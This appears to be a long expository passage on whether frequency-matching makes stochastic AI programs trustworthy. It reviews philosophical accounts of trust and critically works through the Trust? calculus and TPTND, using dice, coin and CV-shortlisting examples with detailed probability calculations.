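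Nickel limits the idea with an example he credits to Kroes. Someone who has bet on heads has no right to be angry at a coin that lands tails, but might justifiably be frustrated with a coin that a vending machine fails to recognise. Likewise, a player is not entitled to a six on the next throw of a simulated die, but can be entitled to a die on which each face has probability 1/6. On this account, a user can trust the die itself, but only to have that distribution, not to give a particular output. If a fair die's observed frequencies fall outside the tolerance by chance, its user has still received everything they were entitled to. Nickel's account therefore fits a standard for the program's probabilities better than one for its observed frequencies.

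Nickel's argument shows more about users than about programs. He says he wants to establish that the attitude exists, not that it is legitimate in the deepest sense. People also get angry at the weather, so anger at a printer doesn't show that the printer deserves trust without the further claim about its function.

According to *Beyond the algorithm*, Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp regard trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they derive an artefact's obligations from its functions. Design functions come from the designer's intentions, and etiological functions come from a history of successful performance. Good will can increase trustworthiness but is not necessary for it. An AI system is trustworthy to the highest degree if it has strong dispositions to fulfil both kinds of function.

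By this standard, a program whose output frequencies match the target is trustworthy if the match comes from a lasting disposition to do what the program is for. The series of runs is then treated as evidence for that disposition. Users cannot choose the target at will. For example, a die with a mistyped probability does not become trustworthy because a player has learned to expect its bias. But if players come to like the biased die and it stays in use for that reason, it may acquire an etiological function that conflicts with its design function. It cannot fulfil both, so it cannot be fully trustworthy.

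Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Trusting*, defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" on other grounds. They want it to refer to the ethically relevant and value-laden aspects of how people design and use AI systems. A school lottery's frequencies may match its official rule exactly while parents dispute the rule. On this usage, the match would not be enough to make the lottery trustworthy, because the word is meant to cover such disputes. The word would add little when applied to a simulated die in a board game, which raises few such questions.

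### Trust as no longer asking

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen accepts that one kind of trust is directed at agents, but argues that people can have another kind towards ropes, the ground or their own memory. To trust something to do a job, in this second sense, is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do it. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept immediately that the thing will do its job, and to turn away questions about whether it will. Strong reasons can still overcome both dispositions.

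A climber halfway up a wall relies on the rope whether or not she trusts it. A beginner keeps worrying about the rope, while an experienced climber gives it no thought and can concentrate on the climb. After a head-on collision, Nguyen relied on other drivers as much as before and his opinion of the average driver had not changed, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. He thinks people need this kind of trust because their attention is limited and they cannot keep questioning everything they rely on.

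Nguyen also answers Baier's test. People who have lived through earthquakes report feeling betrayed by the ground. He explains that we make the things we trust part of our own activity, so their failure feels like the failure of a hand or of our memory. He replies to critics who may call this talk metaphorical that the metaphor would still need explaining, since people who merely relied on the ground would have no reason to choose it. His reply is reasonable, and his distinction between the two climbers holds even if "betrayal" is the wrong word for a rope breaking.

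On this account, a person who is counting a program's outputs does not yet trust it, because they are still questioning it. Trust begins only when they stop. A long series of outputs that matches the target frequencies may persuade them to do so, just as a climber may decide to trust a rope that has held many times. People can therefore fail to trust a program that matches its target perfectly, or trust one that nobody has tested.

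Nguyen's distinction between general and particular doubts is especially useful for random programs. A memory researcher can write about how fallible memory is and still trust her own, so long as she acts without question on what she remembers about breakfast. The user of a random program may need to do the opposite. Suppose a question-answering program is meant to give 95% right answers and 5% wrong ones, and does exactly that. The user then has good reason not to question the overall rate but should still question individual answers, at least when an error would be serious. A player using a simulated die has nothing to question about an individual throw and can stop thinking about the die. Producing outputs at the specified rates is thus a much better reason for unquestioning use where the specification fixes a distribution than where each output is right or wrong.

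Andrea Ferrario and colleagues also connect trust with not checking. In their example, as Durán and Pozzi describe it, a physician monitors a medical AI system until she judges it reliable, and then uses it without looking for further evidence. Ferrario and colleagues call this last stage simple trust. Durán and Pozzi object that one can also rely on something without monitoring it, so it is unclear what the word "trust" adds. This objection has some force, but whichever word we use, we still need to ask whether the physician should stop monitoring.

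### Which randomness matters

In *Trustworthiness in Stochastic Systems*, Chien and Danks (2025) ask when random behaviour gives people a reason not to trust an AI system. By their definition, people trust another party when they make themselves vulnerable because they justifiably expect it to support their relevant values, and accidental benefits are not enough. Since a program does not change when somebody trusts it, they consider one program in one context and ask which users' values it supports, so the same program can be trustworthy for some users and not for others.

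Chien and Danks's running example is a request to an image generator for a picture of a grilled cheese sandwich. Someone who just wants a sandwich will not mind if the type of bread varies from one picture to the next, but will mind a picture of a kitten between two pieces of grilled cheese. Chien and Danks therefore propose a narrower definition of a stochastic system, in which the outputs for a fixed input must vary at or above the level of description that matters to the user, or in ways that go beyond what the user knows. The second condition can apply to a deterministic machine, such as a sandwich-making robot that stops working in hot weather for reasons its owner does not know. It would also cover a language-model server whose answers depend on how many other people are using it.

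One common response to randomness is to remove it, so that the same request always gets the same output. Chien and Danks object that variety is useful in creative work, and that a single fixed answer may look like the best or only one. For a sampling problem, removing randomness is worse than they describe, because a program meant to simulate a die fails if it always gives four.

Another response is to give users a dial that controls how much the outputs vary. A single dial treats all variation alike, but a user may want variety in the size of the sandwich and none in what counts as a sandwich. Separate dials for each stage would take a lot of trial and error to set, and their settings could interact in unexpected ways. Chien and Danks conclude that neither response is enough.

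Chien and Danks propose instead to model the values that shape a system's outputs. Their causal diagram runs from the user's goal through the prompt to the output and the user's interpretation of it. It marks where other values enter through the training data, the developers' default instructions and their *guardrails*, such as rules against toxic text. Researchers might estimate these hidden values statistically, or change one element at a time and observe the effect. Chien and Danks admit that the first method needs a lot of data and may produce variables that do not resemble human values. They also admit that results from the second may not generalise. They report no experiments, so their case for this approach is weaker than their objections to the two existing responses.

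Their verdict on matching frequencies would depend on which outputs the target treats as different. Genco and Primiero's method can answer part of the objection because a target may group outputs. For example, a user who does not care about bread can put all pictures of sandwiches in one group.

Rare outputs are harder to deal with. Suppose the generator produces the kitten once in 10,000 runs, although the target gives it probability 0. The gap is only 0.0001, which is below most tolerances anyone would choose, and 1,000 runs will contain no kitten about 90% of the time. The kitten is harmless, but Chien and Danks also imagine a self-driving car that operates safely 99% of the time and gives no warning when it won't. A passenger who has seen only the safe trips may come to ignore the override controls. A tolerance that is sensible for types of bread would be too loose for the car.

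### Where the choice of word matters

Much of the disagreement between Ryan and the defenders of frequency-based trustworthiness is about the word "trust". In *Prior to Trust*, Petrolo, Kubyshkina and Primiero (2024) define a first sense of trust in which a person has evidence that a system's outputs match the behaviour they expect. They say this can be seen as measuring the system's reliability against a benchmark, and they add a second sense that also takes account of the person's prior beliefs. Ryan agrees that people can rely on AI. He and Petrolo and colleagues could look at the same 600 throws of a die and disagree only about what to call the result. It is also mostly a verbal question whether anger at a printer is a response to broken trust or to failed reliance, since the answer doesn't affect how one tests the printer or when one replaces it.

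Calling a program reliable instead of trustworthy will not settle the dispute about who is responsible for it. Durán and Pozzi describe a later account by Nickel, in which a physician can give a medical AI system limited authority over a decision and expect it to work as it should, but the developers are morally obliged to ensure that it does. One can therefore speak of trust in a program and still hold people responsible for it. Durán and Pozzi point out that developers cannot always foresee what a system that continues to learn will do. A hospital that buys such a system needs an agreement about who pays for its errors, whether the contract uses the word "trustworthy" or "reliable".

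It also matters whether trust is a reason to stop checking. A board-game player loses little by no longer checking a die after a good series of throws. A physician who stops checking a diagnostic program because its overall error rate matches the target will pass its remaining errors on to patients. She could keep checking the cases where an error would do the most harm, but only if she has not concluded from the program's record that checking is unnecessary.

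If trustworthiness is a disposition, as Simion and Kelp argue, a tester should try to find out what produced the matching frequencies before relying on the program under new conditions. For opaque programs, this may mean looking at how people built and validated them, as computational reliabilism recommends. A tester who treats the match itself as trustworthiness has less reason to investigate its cause. Chien and Danks's argument gives the tester a reason to ask users which differences between outputs matter to them before choosing the target, and to set a much smaller tolerance for a dangerous output than for an unusual one.

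## A calculus in which a program's trustworthiness is tested by running it

The Trust? calculus is a formal language by Genco and Primiero in which one program can run another several times and compare the frequencies of its outputs with a target distribution. The calculus contains the programs themselves, while TPTND, Primiero's system of rules for reasoning about observed frequencies, starts from descriptions of programs. The language is too limited for everyday programming, but its rules are exact enough to calculate what the frequency check accepts and rejects, and some of the results differ from what its designers expected.

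### Functions, choices and types

The language extends the λ-calculus, which the logician Alonzo Church devised in the 1930s to describe computation using only functions. Expressions are called *terms*. The term λx.t stands for a function that takes an input x and returns t. Applying the function to an argument means replacing x with the argument wherever x occurs in t. If the language also has numbers and addition, (λx. x + x) 3 becomes 3 + 3. This kind of step is called a *reduction*, and a program runs by reduction until it reaches a *value*, which is its output. Versions with random choice have been known for about four decades but still lack a unified theory, according to *On Probabilistic λ-Calculi* (Dal Lago, 2020).

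In the Trust? calculus, a random choice is a list of terms with their probabilities. A fair coin, in slightly simplified notation, is {1/2: heads, 1/2: tails}, which reduces to heads or tails with probability 1/2 each. The probabilities must be fractions that add up to 1.

Every term also has a *type*, a label for the kind of thing it is or returns. In an everyday programming language, types such as "number" and "text" let the computer reject an attempt to divide text by a number before the program runs. Genco and Primiero use much narrower types. In their die example, each face has its own type, so counting how often each type occurs is the same as counting the faces. The die's type joins these six types with the symbol ⊕. A loaded die has the same type, because ⊕ records which outputs are possible but not how probable they are.

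*A Gradual Probabilistic Lambda Calculus* (2026) describes a language whose types can include probabilities. A programmer can declare that a function returns a truth value at least 95% of the time and leave open how the other 5% divides between truth values and errors. In one example, the function has two branches, which return a truth value with probabilities 0.90 and 0.98, and the programmer has not decided how often it should take the first. If it does so with probability w, it returns a truth value with probability 0.98 − 0.08w, so the declaration can hold as long as w is at most 0.375. The language checks this by solving equations, not by counting the results of repeated runs. But the check requires the probabilities inside each branch, which a user of a black-box program does not have.

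Genco and Primiero prove that, in the Trust? calculus, every run of a typed program with no undefined variables ends in a value. This guarantee restricts which programs can be written. For instance, the calculus cannot express McIver and Morgan's coin-tossing program, which finishes with probability 1 but could in principle run for ever. The calculus also cannot represent a choice from a continuous range, such as a random point on a line.

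### Four throws of a die

Two operators carry out the frequency check. The experiment operator, ↻ₙ, turns a program into a *tuple* (an ordered list) of n copies of that program. The Trust? operator takes a tuple of outputs and returns True if their frequencies are within the tolerance of the target distribution, and False otherwise. The user writes the target and the tolerance into the type of the answer.

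Let D be the fair die {1/6: 1, 1/6: 2, 1/6: 3, 1/6: 4, 1/6: 5, 1/6: 6}. Genco and Primiero test it on four throws, with a target of 1/6 for each face and a tolerance of 0. One possible computation goes like this:

```
Trust?(↻₄ D)
→ Trust?⟨D, D, D, D⟩
→ Trust?⟨2, D, D, D⟩
→ Trust?⟨2, 5, D, D⟩
→ Trust?⟨2, 5, 6, D⟩
→ Trust?⟨2, 5, 6, 3⟩
→ False
```

The first step makes the copies. The next four steps run them from left to right. Each copy reduces to its face with probability 1/6, so this exact series has a probability of 1/1,296. The last step compares frequencies. Faces 2, 3, 5 and 6 each have a frequency of 1/4, which is 1/12 too high, and faces 1 and 4 have a frequency of 0, which is 1/6 too low. The largest gap is 1/6, so the die fails.

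No series of four throws could have passed, because a frequency of exactly 1/6 would require two-thirds of a throw. If the tolerance were 1/6, the die would pass whenever all four throws gave different faces, which happens in about 28% of series.

### Why the copying comes first

The order of copying and running matters. Suppose C is a fair coin and a tester wants ten tosses, written ↻₁₀ C. If the language ran C before copying it, the experiment would consist of ten copies of one result, such as heads.

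This mistake is easy to make inside a larger program. The function λx. ↻₁₀ x takes any program and tests it ten times. Many programming languages evaluate a function's argument before passing it in (*call-by-value*), so the function would receive "heads" instead of the coin. Genco and Primiero therefore use *call-by-name*, which passes the argument as an unexecuted program. They use it throughout the language because otherwise, passing the coin through another function first could run it before the experiment starts.

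Copying one output instead of rerunning the program could make the check reject a correct program or accept an incorrect one. Ten copies of one toss are always at distance 1/2 from the target for a fair coin, so a fair coin would fail at every tolerance below 1/2. If the target were heads every time, with a tolerance of 0, a fair coin would pass half of all experiments, however many copies they contained. With ten separate tosses, it would pass only one experiment in 1,024 on average.

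Call-by-value is also useful when a program needs to reuse a random result. For example, a card game that draws a random card, shows it to the player and adds it to the score needs the same card both times. Genco and Primiero mention a probabilistic calculus in which Ehrhard and Tasson prefer call-by-value so that a random result is fixed before other functions use it.

In the Trust? calculus, the copies make their choices independently because no reduction rule links them. Runs of a real program may not be independent, since restarting it with the same seed before each run gives the same output every time.

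### Testing for even and odd

A user may care about only some of the differences between outputs. To test whether a die shows an even face half the time, Genco and Primiero add two types, *even* and *odd*, and make each face's type a *subtype* of one of them. One type is a subtype of another if its terms can be used wherever the other type is required. Faces 2, 4 and 6 then count as even, and the target needs only two entries, 1/2 for even and 1/2 for odd.

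In the paper's example, ten throws give 2, 1, 5, 4, 6, 3, 4, 4, 1, 5. Five are even and five are odd, so the die passes an even-odd test with a tolerance of 0. The same throws would fail a test of all six faces at that tolerance, since the four came up three times, a frequency about 0.13 above the expected 1/6. The pass was also rather lucky, because a fair die gives exactly five even numbers in ten throws only about a quarter of the time.

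Grouping the outputs hides any fault inside a group. A die that shows only twos and threes, half the time each, is just as likely to pass this test as a fair one.

The tester also has to count the outputs by the same types as the target, a condition that the reduction rule leaves implicit. Genco and Primiero set the distance between two distributions to 1, the maximum, if neither list of types contains the other. Counting the ten throws by face and comparing the result with the even-or-odd target would therefore give a distance of 1.

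Groups can also be used to calculate the probability that a program gives one of several outputs. To find the chance of throwing a five or a six, one puts these two faces in a group, gives the group a target probability of 1, and runs the check on a single throw with a tolerance of 0. The check passes exactly when the throw is a five or a six, so its chance of passing is 1/3.

### More runs can lower the chance of passing

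Genco and Primiero next consider a fair coin with a target of 1/2 for each side and a tolerance of 1/4. Four tosses have 16 equally likely outcomes. Only all heads and all tails fail, so the chance of passing is 14/16. The chances they give for 8 and 12 tosses are higher, and they remark that in general the chance of passing rises with the number of runs, but it does not always rise from one number of tosses to the next.

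| Tosses | Heads needed to pass | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 3 | 14/16 = 0.875 |
| 5 | 2 or 3 | 20/32 = 0.625 |
| 6 | 2 to 4 | 50/64 = 0.781 |
| 7 | 2 to 5 | 112/128 = 0.875 |
| 8 | 2 to 6 | 238/256 = 0.930 |
| 9 | 3 to 6 | 420/512 = 0.820 |
| 12 | 3 to 9 | 3,938/4,096 = 0.961 |

The chance drops after every multiple of four. With four tosses, a single head gives a frequency of 1/4, which is just within the tolerance. With five, a single head gives a frequency of 1/5, which is outside it, and a single tail is outside it too. The three numbers in the original example are all multiples of four, so they show only the peaks.

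A check can be poor even if a fair coin is likely to pass it. A biased coin that shows heads three-quarters of the time passes the four-toss check in 68% of series and the five-toss check in 35%. A fair coin is about 1.3 times as likely as the biased one to pass with four tosses, and about 1.8 times as likely with five. Passing the five-toss check is therefore better evidence that the coin is fair, even though that check rejects more fair coins.

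With a tolerance of 0, adding runs makes a program with the correct output probabilities less likely to pass in the long term. The chance that a fair coin shows heads exactly half the time is about 25% for 10 tosses, 8% for 100 and 2.5% for 1,000. The die examples use this tolerance, perhaps because it keeps the arithmetic simple, but it is unsuitable for testing a program whose output is meant to vary.

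### Confidence and the law of large numbers

Each use of Trust? checks only one series of runs. To assess the program as a whole, Genco and Primiero define its *confidence* with respect to a target as a function f, where f(n) is the probability that the check returns True after n runs, with the tolerance fixed at 1/20. They calculate this probability from the tree of all possible runs, so they need the program's text. Confidence in this sense is not a state of mind and does not depend on results observed so far.

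For a fair coin, f is 0 for one toss, 1/2 for two and 0 again for three, because three tosses cannot come within 1/20 of an even split. It is about 0.73 for 100 tosses and about 0.999 for 1,000.

In these terms, the limit theorem is that f(n) tends to 1 as n grows if the target is the program's own output distribution. The proof uses the strong law of large numbers. For any one output, each run scores 1 if it gives that output and 0 otherwise. The average score over n runs is the output's observed frequency, and the expected score is its probability. By this law, the average of such independent scores converges to the expected score with probability 1. The program has only finitely many outputs, so in almost every endless series of runs, all the frequencies eventually stay within 1/20 of their targets. The share of series that fail the check at the n-th run therefore tends to 0.

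A weaker version of the law would have been enough. The observed frequency of an output with probability p typically deviates from p by √(p(1 − p)/n). This deviation approaches 0 as n grows, so it eventually falls far below any fixed tolerance above 0. f(n) can still fall from one n to the next, as it does for the coin. The theorem also doesn't give the number of runs needed for a given purpose.

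Genco and Primiero use confidence to rank programs. If f and g are the confidence functions of two programs, the first ranks below the second when the ratio f(n)/g(n) tends to a number less than 1, and the two rank equally when it tends to 1. They give a proof that equal ranking is an equivalence relation, which requires every program to rank equally with itself. This fails for a program that always shows heads but is judged as a fair coin, because it can never pass, so its f(n) is always 0, and 0/0 has no value. Excluding such programs would repair the proof but leave unranked the programs that most clearly deserve the lowest rank.

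### Many small gaps

The check uses the largest gap for any single output instead of the standard total variation distance, which equals half the sum of all the gaps. If pᵢ is the target probability of output i and qᵢ its observed frequency, the two measures are

largest gap = max |qᵢ − pᵢ|

total variation = ½ Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|.

The measures agree when there are two or three outputs, so the coin calculations are unaffected. Frequencies that are too high must balance those that are too low, which means that with three outputs one gap always equals the other two combined. With more outputs, many small gaps can add up to a large distance, as with the program that omits half of its 100 equally likely outputs.

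With a tolerance of 1/20, a program can be much worse than this and still pass. Suppose it gives only 17 of the 100 outputs, equally often. Each of the 17 has a probability of about 0.059 instead of 0.01, a gap of 0.049, and each missing output has a gap of 0.01. These gaps are all within the tolerance, so the program's confidence tends to 1, even though its total variation distance from the target is 0.83. If there were a million equally likely outputs, a program could give only 20 of them, equally often, and its confidence would still tend to 1.

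In *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, which is about comparing two unknown distributions by sampling, Batu, Fortnow and colleagues (2010) point out a related weakness of the ℓ₂ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared gaps. It can be tiny even when the distributions have no output in common. For example, if two programs each choose evenly among 100 outputs, with none shared, the ℓ₂ distance is about 0.14 and the largest gap is only 0.01, although the total variation distance is 1, its maximum.

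Genco and Primiero avoid the mistake in this extreme case because their definition sets the distance to 1 when neither list of outputs contains the other. This rule doesn't help with the program that omits half its outputs, since every output it gives is on the target's list. The rule can also exaggerate a small difference. Suppose a program with 100 equally likely outputs runs 300 times. About five outputs will probably be missing by chance. If the program also prints one output that is not on the list, the distance jumps to 1, whereas that output would have counted for only 1/300 if nothing had been missing. The tester can prevent the jump by entering the missing outputs with a frequency of 0, which the definition seems to allow, but then the result depends on how the tester chooses to record them.

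The weaker measures can need fewer samples. Batu and colleagues give a test for ℓ₂ distance whose sample size does not depend on the number of possible outputs, while the obvious test for total variation needs a sample size at least proportional to that number. A strict measure also rejects good programs when they are run too few times. If a correct program with 100 equally likely outputs runs 100 times, about 37 outputs will be missing by chance, and the total variation distance will be about 0.37. Total variation, the standard measure, is still the better choice when a user cares about sets of outputs. Using it in the Trust? calculus would not affect the limit theorem, because if each of finitely many gaps shrinks to 0, so does their sum.

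### Where the tolerance of 1/20 comes from

Genco and Primiero fix the tolerance at 1/20 in their definition of confidence because 0.05 is a standard choice in statistics. They write that people in statistics often call it the level of significance or P-value. But a tolerance is the size of a gap between frequencies, whereas the other two are probabilities. A significance level is the probability, chosen in advance, with which a test may reject a true hypothesis. A P-value is the probability, calculated from the data, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true.

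With a tolerance of 1/20, a fair coin fails the check in about 27% of series of 100 tosses, 4% of series of 400 and 0.1% of series of 1,000. A significance test at the 5% level instead adjusts the permitted gap to keep the share of rejected fair coins near 5%. It allows a gap of about 0.10 for 100 tosses, 0.05 for 400 and 0.03 for 1,000. The two procedures happen to agree at around 400 tosses.

A fixed tolerance can be useful because it lets the user decide how large a fault matters. With enough runs, a significance test will reject a coin that shows heads 50.1% of the time, a bias that would hardly matter in a board game. But the tolerance should be chosen for the program's purpose rather than by statistical custom. A tolerance of 1/20 allows a die to show a six in almost 22% of throws. For an output that should occur 1% of the time, it allows anything from 0% to 6%.

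### Slightly wrong programs

In their introduction, Genco and Primiero write that if a program does not compute according to the target, more runs will only confirm that we should not trust it. This is true only if the program is off target by more than the tolerance. The table gives the approximate chance that coins with different biases pass as fair when the tolerance is 1/20.

| Probability of heads | 100 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 10,000 tosses | Limit |
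|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 73% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.54 | 59% | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 52% | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.56 | 45% | 27% | 2% | 0% |

More tosses make the coin with a bias of 0.04 *more* likely to pass. This does not contradict the limit theorem, which covers only programs that match the target exactly. But it means that a program's confidence can tend to 1 even if the program does not match its target. The ranking also cannot separate the first two coins in the table, because the ratio of their confidence functions tends to 1.

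A test could separate fair coins from biased ones if its tolerance shrank as the number of runs grew, but more slowly than the chance variation in the frequencies. A tolerance of 1 divided by the cube root of the number of runs would work, giving 0.1 for 1,000 runs and 0.01 for a million. A fair coin's chance of passing would still tend to 1, while a biased coin's would tend to 0, however small the bias. That would be too strict for a user who can accept heads 54% of the time. For that user, the fixed tolerance gives the right verdict on the second coin, and the only mistake is to describe it as exact agreement.

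### Proofs of trust and black-box programs

In the Trust? calculus, the type of the answer True includes a target and a tolerance, but the typing rules also let anyone write True with any target without running an experiment, so a reader has to know how the answer was produced. Genco's later system changes this by using *dependent types*, which are types that can mention particular programs. A type can then serve as a statement about a program, and a term of that type as its proof. For example, the type Trust(x, f) is the statement that program x is trustworthy by the standard f, a function that supplies the target probabilities for x and the tolerance.

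To prove the statement, one must show that the program gives each output that has a non-zero target probability with some probability z, and that z differs from the target by less than the tolerance. Each output is again compared separately. Because the difference must be strictly less than the tolerance, no program can pass with a tolerance of 0. Even a sorting program that is always right needs a small positive tolerance.

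When a program's text is known, the rules derive z from the tree of its possible runs, as in the older calculus. The proof doesn't require running the program, and its result doesn't depend on chance.

Black-box programs, which Genco represents by oracles, need another source for z. An outside function supplies an oracle's outputs. When a tuple contains n copies of the oracle, this function receives the whole expression with a gap in place of each copy and fills all the gaps in one step. If an output fills m of the n gaps, the rules let one conclude that the oracle gives that output with probability m/n. This observed frequency replaces the unknown probability, so the same definition of trust covers both kinds of program.

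The rule for establishing the claim about every expected output seems to need repair. It requires a list of outputs that the program gives, with probabilities adding up to 1, and a proof for each output on the list, but it requires nothing for outputs that the target includes and the program never gives. Suppose the target is 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, the tolerance is 0.15, and the program gives A half the time and B half the time. The gaps for A and B are only 0.1, so the rule as written would certify the program even though it never gives C. The older Trust? operator would reject the program after a long series of runs, because the gap for C is 0.2. Adding a premise for each output in the target would fix the rule.

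Replacing probabilities with frequencies causes a harder problem. An oracle may fill two gaps with heads and tails, and three gaps with heads, heads and tails. The rules yield a probability of 1/2 for heads from the first tuple and 2/3 from the second. Both frequencies are accurate, but at most one can be the probability of heads. Since a proof of trust requires only that *some* z be close enough to the target, the tester may use the pair and ignore the triple. The rules set no minimum number of runs and do not require different series to agree. Anyone relying on such a proof for a black-box program would still need to know how long the series was and how many others the tester had tried.

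## Rules for concluding trust or distrust from observed frequencies

An observed frequency is hard to judge without knowing how many runs produced it. In Trustworthy Probabilistic Typed Natural Deduction (TPTND), every statement about frequencies includes the number of runs, and the threshold for trust can depend on that number. D'Asaro, Genco and Primiero (2022), in *Checking trustworthiness of probabilistic computations in a typed natural deduction system*, designed TPTND for reasoning about programs that may be opaque, such as AI classifiers. Someone first runs the program and records its outputs, then applies TPTND's rules to that record to derive a verdict.

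### Statements about probabilities and runs

The logician Gerhard Gentzen introduced natural deduction, a style of formal proof, in the 1930s. Each logical word has introduction rules for concluding a statement that contains it, and elimination rules for drawing conclusions from such a statement. For example, the introduction rule for "and" lets us conclude "A and B" from A and B separately, and the elimination rules let us conclude A or conclude B from "A and B". TPTND has both kinds of rules for the word *Trust*.

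A line in a TPTND proof has the form Γ ⊢ φ, which means that φ holds under the assumptions Γ. The assumptions give the probabilities of outputs. There are three main kinds of statement about an output α:

| Statement | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `x : α_a` | theoretical probability | An ideal die shows five with probability 1/6 |
| `t_n : α_ã` | expected probability | In 30 throws of die t, the expected share of fives is 1/6 |
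| `t_n : α_f` | observed frequency | In 30 throws of die t, 8 showed five, a frequency of 4/15 |

One rule derives the expected probability in a series of runs from a theoretical probability. No rule derives an observed frequency from an expected probability, since observed frequencies come only from running the program. The *sampling* rule turns the outputs of single runs into a frequency, and the *update* rule pools two series, weighting each frequency by its number of runs. In one example, four throws of a die give 1, 1, 5, 6 and four more give 3, 1, 5, 6. The frequency of ones is 1/2 in the first series and 1/4 in the second, so it is 3/8 in the pooled series.

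Nobody in this example knows the die's distribution. TPTND represents an unknown distribution by assigning each output the interval from 0 to 1 instead of a single probability. It represents black-box programs in the same way.

### Four rules for trust and distrust

The rule for introducing trust has three premises, written above the line:

```
Γ ⊢ x : α_a      Δ ⊢ u_n : α_f      |a − f| ≤ ε(n)
---------------------------------------------------
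              Γ, Δ ⊢ Trust(u_n : α_f)
```

Γ is the target distribution, in which the output α has probability a. The program u has distribution Δ, which may be unknown, and in n runs it gave α with frequency f. The rule yields trust if a and f differ by at most the threshold ε(n). A matching rule yields distrust, written *UTrust*, if they differ by more. The threshold is a tolerance that may change with the number of runs.

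The elimination rules allow conclusions about probabilities from a verdict of trust or distrust. From trust, one may conclude that the observed frequency fits some probability between a − ε(n) and a + ε(n), where a is the target probability and ε(n) is the threshold, and from distrust, that it fits some probability outside that range. With a target of 1/6 and a threshold of 0.1, the range is 0.067 to 0.267. Either conclusion can be wrong about the program's real probability, since chance can push a good program's frequency outside the range or a bad program's frequency inside it.

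In their examples, D'Asaro and colleagues set the threshold with a 95% confidence interval, a range of probabilities calculated from the observed frequency. The exact version excludes any probability under which a frequency at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time. Exact intervals contain the program's real probability in at least 95% of series of runs. The researchers trust the program if the target probability lies in the interval and distrust it otherwise.

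This procedure does not quite fit the rules, because the interval depends on the observed frequency f as well as on n. One head in ten tosses is compatible with a heads probability of 0.44, a gap of 0.34, but five fives in ten throws are incompatible with a probability of 1/6, a slightly smaller gap of 0.33. No single value of ε(10) gives both results. Letting the threshold depend on f too would fix this.

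### A die, a coin and a shortlist

The table gives the recomputed exact intervals for the examples in the paper.

| Output counted | Result | 95% interval | Target | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fives from an unknown die | 5 of 10 | 0.187 to 0.813 | 1/6 | distrust |
| Fives from the same die | 8 of 30 | 0.123 to 0.459 | 1/6 | trust |
| Heads from an unknown coin | 1 of 10 | 0.003 to 0.445 | 0.5 | distrust |
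| Heads from the same coin | 1 of 10 | 0.003 to 0.445 | 0.3 | trust |
| Women on a shortlist | 3 of 10 | 0.067 to 0.652 | 0.52 | trust |
| Women on a longer shortlist | 7 of 30 | 0.099 to 0.423 | 0.52 | distrust |
| Women on a shortlist | 3 of 10 | 0.067 to 0.652 | 0.7 | distrust |

In the die example, someone wants to know whether an unfamiliar die is safe for a betting game. The first ten throws include five fives. A fair die gives five or more fives in ten throws only about 1.5% of the time, so the first verdict is distrust. The next 20 throws include three fives, and the verdict for all 30 throws is trust. Both verdicts remain provable, and they do not contradict each other because each applies to a different series.

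A gambler should still hesitate to trust the die, because the 30 throws are equally compatible with one that shows five 40% of the time. The verdict also covers only fives, so the die could fail the test on sixes or never show one. Checking every face would fix the second problem, but it would also give a fair die six chances to fail.

The coin fails the test for a fair coin after landing heads once in ten tosses. D'Asaro and colleagues then use a rule called *contraction*, which replaces a range of possible probabilities with a value that the user selects. They select 0.3, and the coin is now trusted on the same ten tosses. Any value from 0.003 to 0.445 would have given the same result. If a manufacturer had promised a heads probability of 0.3 before the tosses, this result would be modest evidence that the promise was true. But it is no evidence if the user picked the value from that interval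 after the tosses, because the coin could not have failed.

The third example is closed-source software that shortlists CVs. The target is the share of women in the Italian population, which the paper takes to be 0.52. With ten shortlisted candidates, the verdict is trust if two to eight are women. (The paper puts the upper limit at nine, but the exact interval for nine women starts at 0.555, which is above the target.) With 30 candidates, the verdict is trust if 10 to 21 are women.

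D'Asaro and colleagues say that a successful derivation would certify that the software has no inherent gender bias. The target is a poor choice for this, because the software can select only from people who apply. If a quarter of the applicants are women, a gender-blind selection would produce about 7 women out of 30, yet the conclusion is distrust. If 80% of the applicants are women and only half of those shortlisted are, the conclusion is trust. The example distinguishes four categories, including women and men who were not shortlisted, so the data for a better comparison would be available, but the derivation uses only the share of women among those selected.

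A vendor who wants the certificate also has an incentive to test as little as possible. If the software picks a woman for each place with probability 0.3, it earns trust in about 85% of shortlists of ten but only about 41% of shortlists of 30.

### Trust after a single throw

The effect is most extreme with a single run. If the unknown die is thrown once and shows five, the probability of that result is just p, the die's probability of showing five, so the exact interval runs from 0.025 to 1. The target of 1/6 is in this interval, so the verdict is trust, as it would be for a target of 0.5 or 0.99. The Trust? operator would reject the die at any tolerance below 5/6, because the observed frequency of 1 is 5/6 above the target.

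With a 95% interval, a program counts as trustworthy until there is enough evidence against it, whereas a small fixed tolerance requires enough evidence in its favor first. With a tolerance of 1/20, the Trust? operator would return False for every row in the table above, including the three that count as trustworthy in TPTND.

D'Asaro and colleagues describe trust as a form of hypothesis testing. The hypothesis is that the program has the target probability, and trust means that the data have not ruled this out. Trust therefore comes easily, since a single throw can hardly rule anything out. For a single five to lead to trust, ε(1) must be at least 5/6. The elimination rule then gives a range from 1/6 − 5/6 to 1/6 + 5/6, which includes every possible probability, so one can conclude nothing about the die from the verdict.

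TPTND has another rule that makes better use of a few runs by applying Bayes' theorem, which updates the probabilities of rival hypotheses using data. In the paper's example, a bag holds two fair coins, one that shows heads with probability 0.8 and two that show heads with probability 0.9. Someone draws a coin and gets two heads in three tosses. The probability that the coin is fair rises from 0.40 to 0.46, while the probabilities that it is a 0.8 or a 0.9 coin become about 0.24 and 0.30. The exact interval for two heads in three tosses runs from 0.094 to 0.992, so the trust rule would accept the coin as any of the three types. The Bayesian rule ranks the types, but it requires knowing beforehand which coins are in the bag.

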